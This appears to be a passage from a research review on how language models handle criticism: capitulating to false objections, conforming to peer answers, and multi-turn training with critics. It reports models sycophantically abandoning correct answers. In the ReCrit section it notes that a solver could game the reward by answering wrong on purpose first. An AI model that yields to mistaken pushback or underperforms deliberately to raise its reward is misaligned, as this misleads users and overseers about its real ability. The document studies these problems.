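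The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* lost many right answers and corrected few wrong ones when told that every answer was incorrect. The objection evidently made the model change its answers without helping it find better ones. In one control condition, the model received a neutral request to review its work and lost only 3 to 6% of its right answers, so the objection itself caused most of the losses. In another, the model answered again from scratch and corrected about 17% of its wrong answers, nearly three times as many as it did after the objection.

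Giving in was not clearly unreasonable here, because the model's first answers were right only 29 to 42% of the time and it had no way to detect that the comments were uninformative. The model is also a weak example of long reasoning, since its chains of thought averaged fewer than 500 tokens and seldom revisited a step.

In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on geometry and physics questions about computer-generated images. If a model answered correctly, a simulated user objected and, in most conditions, proposed a wrong answer. If the model answered incorrectly, the user proposed the right answer. The table gives results for six models on questions that required only looking at the image and on those that required several steps.

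| Model | Reasoning effort | Gave up right answer, looking | Corrected wrong answer, looking | Gave up right answer, several steps | Corrected wrong answer, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Low | 2.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 4.8% | 33.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.8% | 58.9% | 44.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 29.3% | 58.1% | 44.1% | 55.2% |
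| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 57.5% | 63.9% | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low | 70.8% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 64.6% |

The models that gave in least to false criticism also accepted the fewest true corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted true and false claims about equally often, while Sol was better at telling them apart, at least on the easier questions. Jawaid and colleagues warn against comparing the two acceptance rates directly, because the rate for false claims covers questions the model got right and the rate for true claims covers questions it got wrong. The models reasoned little or not at all, so the test doesn't show whether long reasoning would have helped.

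On a different set of questions, the same ten models did better when they saw real answers from other models with short justifications. All ten made more corrections than in a control condition where the prompt just asked for a final answer, and five of them gave up no more right answers than in that condition. Three invented peers who all gave the same answer had a much stronger effect. With them, Opus 5 corrected 82.5% of its wrong answers and gave up 16.2% of its right ones.

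Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, come closest to testing whether reasoning helps models both keep right answers and accept true corrections. They told 23 open models that a group of other models all preferred a different answer, which was wrong if the model had answered correctly and right if it hadn't. Instructions meant to make models firmer also made them less willing to accept true corrections. On MMLU, the strongest earlier method preserved 7.9 points of right answers but lost 15.3 points of corrections.

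Hussain and Nielbo then let the models reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with answering immediately. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Questions | Right answers kept | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
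| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reasoning improved both figures only on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it gave the models an independent check on the group's answer. SimpleQA questions can't be answered by reasoning. The models could reason about GPQA questions, but they got only 36.9% of them right on their own, so their reasoning was usually a poor check. The researchers divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result somewhat, although a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

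That result supports the idea that reasoning makes models more selective, but only on problems they can solve, and the reasoning came from a step-by-step prompt, not from training. In both this study and Jawaid and colleagues', a true correction usually gave the answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues' solvers had to work it out from a critique. None of these studies compared a reasoning-trained model with its ordinary counterpart on both sound critiques that don't reveal the answer and mistaken critiques of right answers.

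## Training models to use corrections

In single-turn training, a solver gets no practice using a critic's feedback. To provide that practice, several groups in 2025 and 2026 inserted feedback between the solver's attempts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the solver for eventually reaching the right answer.

A solver can earn this kind of reward without using the feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the training objective would still be well defined if meaningless tokens replaced every comment, and that a solver might learn to ignore the comments. It could also raise its score by guessing something new each time. A better score after training may therefore mean that the solver has learned to use a comment's content, or only that it has learned to change its answer, a difference that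 matters most when the comment is wrong.

### Practice with "try again"

Liu and colleagues trained a model using feedback with almost no content. The model had up to five attempts at each mathematics problem and received only "try again" after each failure. They call this unary feedback because the model receives only one kind of message.

Two additions to the reward discourage slow and repetitive guessing. If the solver is right on turn t, has given E distinct answers and has used T turns, it earns

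R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

The first term is zero if the solver never gets the answer right. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so each extra turn halves the reward for success. The weight λ determines how much repetition lowers the reward.

If λ is 0.1 and the solver answers the Alice puzzle with six, six, eight and then seven, it earns 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for being right on turn 4. Three of its four answers are distinct, so the penalty is 0.1 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.025, and the total is 0.0375. Without the repeated six, it would have been right on turn 3 and earned 0.125. Five sixes in a row earn −0.08, while five different wrong answers earn zero, so the penalty favors variety whether or not the new answers make sense.

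The main experiments used Qwen2.5 3B, and others used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training with unary feedback raised success within five attempts by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. On held-out problems of the kind used in training, the 3B model's score rose from 79.7% to 88.5%, and the other four gained 5.5 to 10.9 points. The share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, in contrast to the models that repeated one wrong answer five times. Training with ten turns instead of five brought no significant further gain.

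A solver that received the message in both training and testing peaked more than 8% higher than one that received a blank in its place, but rewording the message at test time changed little. Such a message can teach a solver at most to try something different after a failure.

Even that lesson transferred poorly to some tasks. After unary-feedback training on mathematics, the 3B model solved only 52.3% of GPQA's four-option questions in five attempts and the 7B model 56.9%, although trying each option once would have solved them all. On the questions they missed, the models must have repeated options they had already tried, unless many replies had no readable answer. The 3B model did much better on MMLU, scoring 85.2%, compared with 66.8% after single-turn training.

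### A contrary result on grade-school problems

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025; a different Liu, at Tencent) dispute the comparison behind these gains in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. The earlier study describes testing its single-turn baseline on independent attempts without feedback, and its multi-turn model on successive attempts with feedback. A model that can see its failed answers has an advantage regardless of how it was trained, so part of the 14% gain may come from this difference in testing.

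One study trained Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K with either single-turn or multi-turn training, then tested each version on eight successive attempts with feedback and on eight independent attempts. The feedback told the model that its response was wrong or badly formatted and that it should reflect and try again. Multi-turn training gave no clear advantage on successive attempts and made the model worse on independent ones.

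The rewards probably explain some of that loss. Two of the three versions rewarded a right answer on the eighth turn as much as one on the first, so they did little to encourage a correct first answer. The third gave a reward of 1/log₂(t + 1) for a right answer on turn t (1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third), and its loss was smaller. Liu and colleagues, whose reward falls faster, report that multi-turn training also improved first attempts.

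The test used GSM8K, which leaves little room for improvement, since the single-turn 3B model in the first study already solved 93.0% of it in five attempts. Liu, Song and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 for testing, which should make eight independent attempts nearly identical, so the score for independent attempts may reflect only one attempt. Their result casts doubt on the size of the gain from "try again", but it is weak evidence about harder problems or more informative feedback.

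### A critic that has seen the solution

Klissarov and colleagues trained with written comments. They needed a great many, and using a stronger model to write them would have been expensive. For the best solvers, no stronger model was available. They therefore used the same model as solver and critic, and gave only the critic the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. Finding the flaw in an answer is much easier with the solution at hand, so the critic can be useful without being more capable than the solver.

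The training exchanges follow the same loop as the group's tests of untrained models. The solver receives a reward of 1 if it gets the answer right before the turns run out and 0 otherwise. Any dataset of problems with checkable answers can supply such exchanges. The 0.3% leak rate in the tests of untrained models suggests that critics seldom gave the answer away, though a hint can reveal most of the solution without stating the answer.

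The first solver was Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, trained on olympiad-style problems and tested on 500 others. The new method, in which the solver practises with a critic, improved first answers as much as supervised training on solutions and single-turn reinforcement learning did, but its lead over them grew with each comment. The solver trained this way also made better use of comments on programming problems, which were outside its training and where single-turn training hardly helped.

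Practice at using corrections also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning-trained model, even though its chains of thought already contain criticism and revision. Klissarov and colleagues trained it using a private set of harder mathematics problems. On HardMath2, the trained Flash with a critic came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a considerably larger model. Single-turn training on mathematics improved Flash only slightly.

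The table shows how far the training carried over to other tasks. In the first three tasks, a critic commented after each failure. The other five had no critic, and the solver acted over several turns in a game or another environment. In the Only Connect Wall puzzle, the solver sorts clues into groups.

| Task | Untrained Flash | Single-turn training | Training with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
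| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Code editing | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

On the three tasks with a critic, the average score rose by 7 points, and two thirds of that gain came from Linguini. On the ten tasks without a critic, which include poker and film recommendations, the average rose by almost 5 points. The trained solver beat the other two on seven of these ten tasks, but most of the average gain came from the maze, wall and circuit tasks, and code editing got worse. The gains without a critic suggest that the solver learned something broader than taking corrections, perhaps to make more use of any new information it receives during an exchange.

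More single-turn training on mathematics left Flash's average on the first three tasks unchanged at 31.9% (middle column), so it made the solver neither better nor worse at using a critic. This result is relevant to the claim that reasoning training makes models less responsive to correction, but Flash had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and any harm could have occurred earlier.

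### Evidence that the solver reads the comments

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gains to a greater tendency to change predictions in response to new information in the prompt, which they call in-context plasticity. Their evidence is three pairs of transcripts on HardMath2 problems, in which the untrained Flash repeats itself and the trained one does not. They don't report how often answers were repeated over the whole test, so it is unclear how common the change is.

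The examples show the trained solver doing more than trying different approaches. In one, the critic's feedback disputed a term in an equation that the trained solver had derived for a thin layer near the boundary. The solver's output first stated that the equation seemed correct based on its earlier analysis, then raised the possibility that it had used the wrong scale. The solver redid the derivation with a different scale, which eliminated the term, and reached the right answer. On the same problem, the untrained solver's output acknowledged the critic's request to look elsewhere, but the solver kept its old approach.

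The new method differs from single-turn training in both the number of attempts and the presence of comments, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from each. Separating the two effects would require a comparison that is missing here, with a solver that practises for the same number of turns but is told only "try again".

Klissarov and colleagues also trained the solver to predict the critic's comments from the failed attempt alone, without the reference solution. At test time, the model commented on its own answers and scored higher than a solver with a critic that knew the solution. This is surprising if the critic's comments are useful because it knows the solution. The same model wrote both the comments and the answers, so the result doesn't show which of the two had improved.

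### Written critiques against a bare verdict

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback for training Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning-trained model. In one, a much larger Qwen3 model critiqued Llama's first answer before Llama answered again. In the control, Llama instead received a sentence stating only whether its answer was correct. Training with critiques gave better results on both first and second answers, on logic puzzles and on mathematics, with one exception for first answers to the puzzles.

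The advantage on second answers is hard to interpret because a solver that receives a critique during the test has more help, whatever it learned in training. First answers come before any feedback, so an advantage there has to come from training. That advantage shows that a model can learn something from the text of a critique that it can't learn from a verdict.

Song and colleagues were mainly interested in first answers, because users usually want a good answer straight away. They looked for ways to use critiques in training so that the model would answer better even without a critic. One method, self-distillation, trains the solver to respond to the original question with the answer it wrote after the critique. The other adds the task of predicting the critique, much as Klissarov and colleagues did.

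The group comparison in R1's training algorithm causes a problem for self-distillation. If every revised answer in a group is right, each one's score equals the group's average and the solver learns nothing from them. If each of N revisions succeeds with probability p, they are all right or all wrong with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.9 and N = 8 that is 43%, and it grows as the critiques get better. Song and colleagues therefore compare each revised answer's score with the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, a successful revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, even when all the other revisions succeeded too.

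The table gives accuracy on first answers, without feedback. Knights and Knaves puzzles are about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Shortest Path | Binary Matrix | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 37.6% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 37.3% | 38.5% | 12.5% | 52.6% |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 38.4% | 95.0% | 52.3% |
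| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 83.0% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 90.5% | 97.8% | 56.7% |

Multi-turn training alone usually improved first answers no more than single-turn training did, although it improved them much more on Binary Matrix. The two new methods improved results greatly on puzzles, where the training and test problems are very similar, but by only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500.

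### Critiques only when every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques for problems where every attempt fails, which ordinary training wastes. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem. If some succeed, training proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, GPT-4o reads them and writes one comment on the main error and how to fix it. The solver then makes eight new attempts with that comment in a fixed slot at the start of its chain of thought. There can be up to two such rounds.

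If the comment turns eight failures into eight successes, the usual comparison within a group again provides no training signal, because all the attempts have the same outcome. MulFeRL then pairs each new success with an earlier failure and trains the solver to favour the success. If all the new attempts fail, the solver learns nothing from the problem.

Li, Li and colleagues used MulFeRL to train Qwen3 4B on 4,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, with one attempt per question and no feedback. The model's average score rose from 50.3% to 68.4%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary single-turn training. They then repeated the training with weaker critics, using MulFeRL and two rival methods: Song and colleagues' critique prediction, and Critique-GRPO, which adds a critique-guided revision to each group of attempts.

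| Critic during training | Predicting the critique | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The untrained solver itself | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

These figures are good evidence that the content of the feedback matters. Within each column, only the comments change, while the rest of the procedure, including the extra attempts, stays the same. With the weakest critic, MulFeRL loses its whole advantage over single-turn training, so the extra attempts alone can't have produced that advantage.

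The top row also shows that bad criticism can make training worse, since both rival methods ended about 3 points below single-turn training without any critic. MulFeRL presumably avoided this because it learns from a comment only after a program has confirmed that some new attempt is right, so a useless comment wastes time but doesn't teach the model anything false.

The comment's position made a smaller difference. With the same comments in the ordinary prompt instead of the slot, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 24.0% to 20.7% on AIME and from 78.7% to 77.7% on MATH-500. The AIME difference is one problem out of 30, averaged over five runs.

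The work above uses corrections to train a model. To study the separate question of training a model to use corrections, Li, Li and colleagues let solvers revise their answers with GPT-4o's comments on TheoremQA, a set of questions that apply mathematical theorems. Every solver improved, and the MulFeRL solver had the highest score on every turn before the curves levelled off. But it started about 6 points ahead of the single-turn solver, so its higher scores throughout may only reflect that initial lead.

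A critic could also learn to give better comments. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics with rewards that depended on how well the solver revised. The comments became more helpful, but the critics stayed poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the overall gains were small. Such a critic is fine in a training loop where a program passes it only wrong answers, but in ordinary use it would object to right answers as well.

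### Rewarding the change in correctness

None of the solvers so far had to defend a right answer against an objection in the main training exchange. Either the exchange ended once the answer was right, or the critic appeared only after a failure, so every objection was justified. Solvers trained this way could reasonably learn that an objection always means the answer is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method might encourage sycophancy but leave the question open. Tayal and colleagues warn more generally that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones.

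Xu and colleagues designed ReCrit to prevent this. Their solver answers a science question, receives a message and answers again, whether or not its first answer was right. The message may oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask for a check, and the software picks the tone at random. Tone therefore carries no information, and "change the answer after criticism" is no longer a good rule. The reward depends on both answers:

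| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These rewards set a threshold for changing an answer. Suppose the old answer is right with probability p and the best alternative with probability r. Changing the answer lowers the reward by 1.6 if the old answer was right (from +0.6 to −1.0) and raises it by 1.1 if the alternative is right (from −0.1 to +1.0). Changing therefore raises the expected reward only if 1.1r > 1.6p, so the alternative has to be about 1.45 times as likely to be right as the old answer. A reward for the final answer alone would favour changing as soon as the alternative was slightly more likely.

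When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4, the threshold fell to 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14. The solver then gave up more right answers, which fits the same calculation. It also corrected fewer wrong ones, which the threshold doesn't explain.

A solver receives more reward for correcting a mistake than for being right twice, so it could increase its reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Training concentrates on the second answer, which removes most of this incentive. First-answer accuracy rose by about a point for the larger of the two models tested and fell by about a point for the smaller.

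The models were Qwen3.5 9B and 4B, tested on questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. Accuracy after the message rose from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9B model and from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4B model. For the 9B model, Xu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The middle columns below show their averages as shares of the answers that were initially wrong or right.

| Version of the 9B model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Accuracy after the message |
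|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.1% | 5.9% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 7.1% | 8.3% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change in correctness | 13.9% | 7.3% | 50.1% |
| With the weights above | 13.5% | 4.7% | 51.2% |
| With training focused on the second answer | 15.2% | 3.6% | 53.0% |
| With a separate finalising model | 25.4% | 9.8% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the solver change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with no benefit. The full reward made its changes more selective. Up to the fifth row, the solver corrected three times as many of its mistakes as the untrained model and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It scored 53.0%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.9% for Critique-GRPO.

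The last row partly undoes this. The finalising model is a second model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. It seems to act as another attempt at the question. Xu and colleagues say it consolidates the answer into a consistent form, but a change of format would be unlikely to correct so many more mistakes or nearly triple the share of right answers given up. The headline results include the finalising model, while the rival methods were tested without one.

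With the finalising model, the 4B solver was not selective on the biomedical questions. It gave up 12 of its 42 right answers (29%) and corrected 31 of its 130 wrong ones (24%). The untrained model gave up 2 of 43 right answers. Accuracy rose only because the solver started with many more wrong answers than right ones. It did far better on earth science, correcting 57 of 153 wrong answers (37%) and giving up 9 of 97 right ones (9%).

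ReCrit's messages contain nothing specific to the problem (a typical neutral one is "Can you verify your reasoning?"), so the solver can learn when to trust its own rechecking but not how to weigh a critic's reasons. Methods that train on written critiques do provide reasons, but only when the answer is wrong, so the solver doesn't learn when to keep its answer. ReCrit's reward would work just as well with a mix of sound and mistaken written critiques, and the solver would then have to read them to know which to follow.
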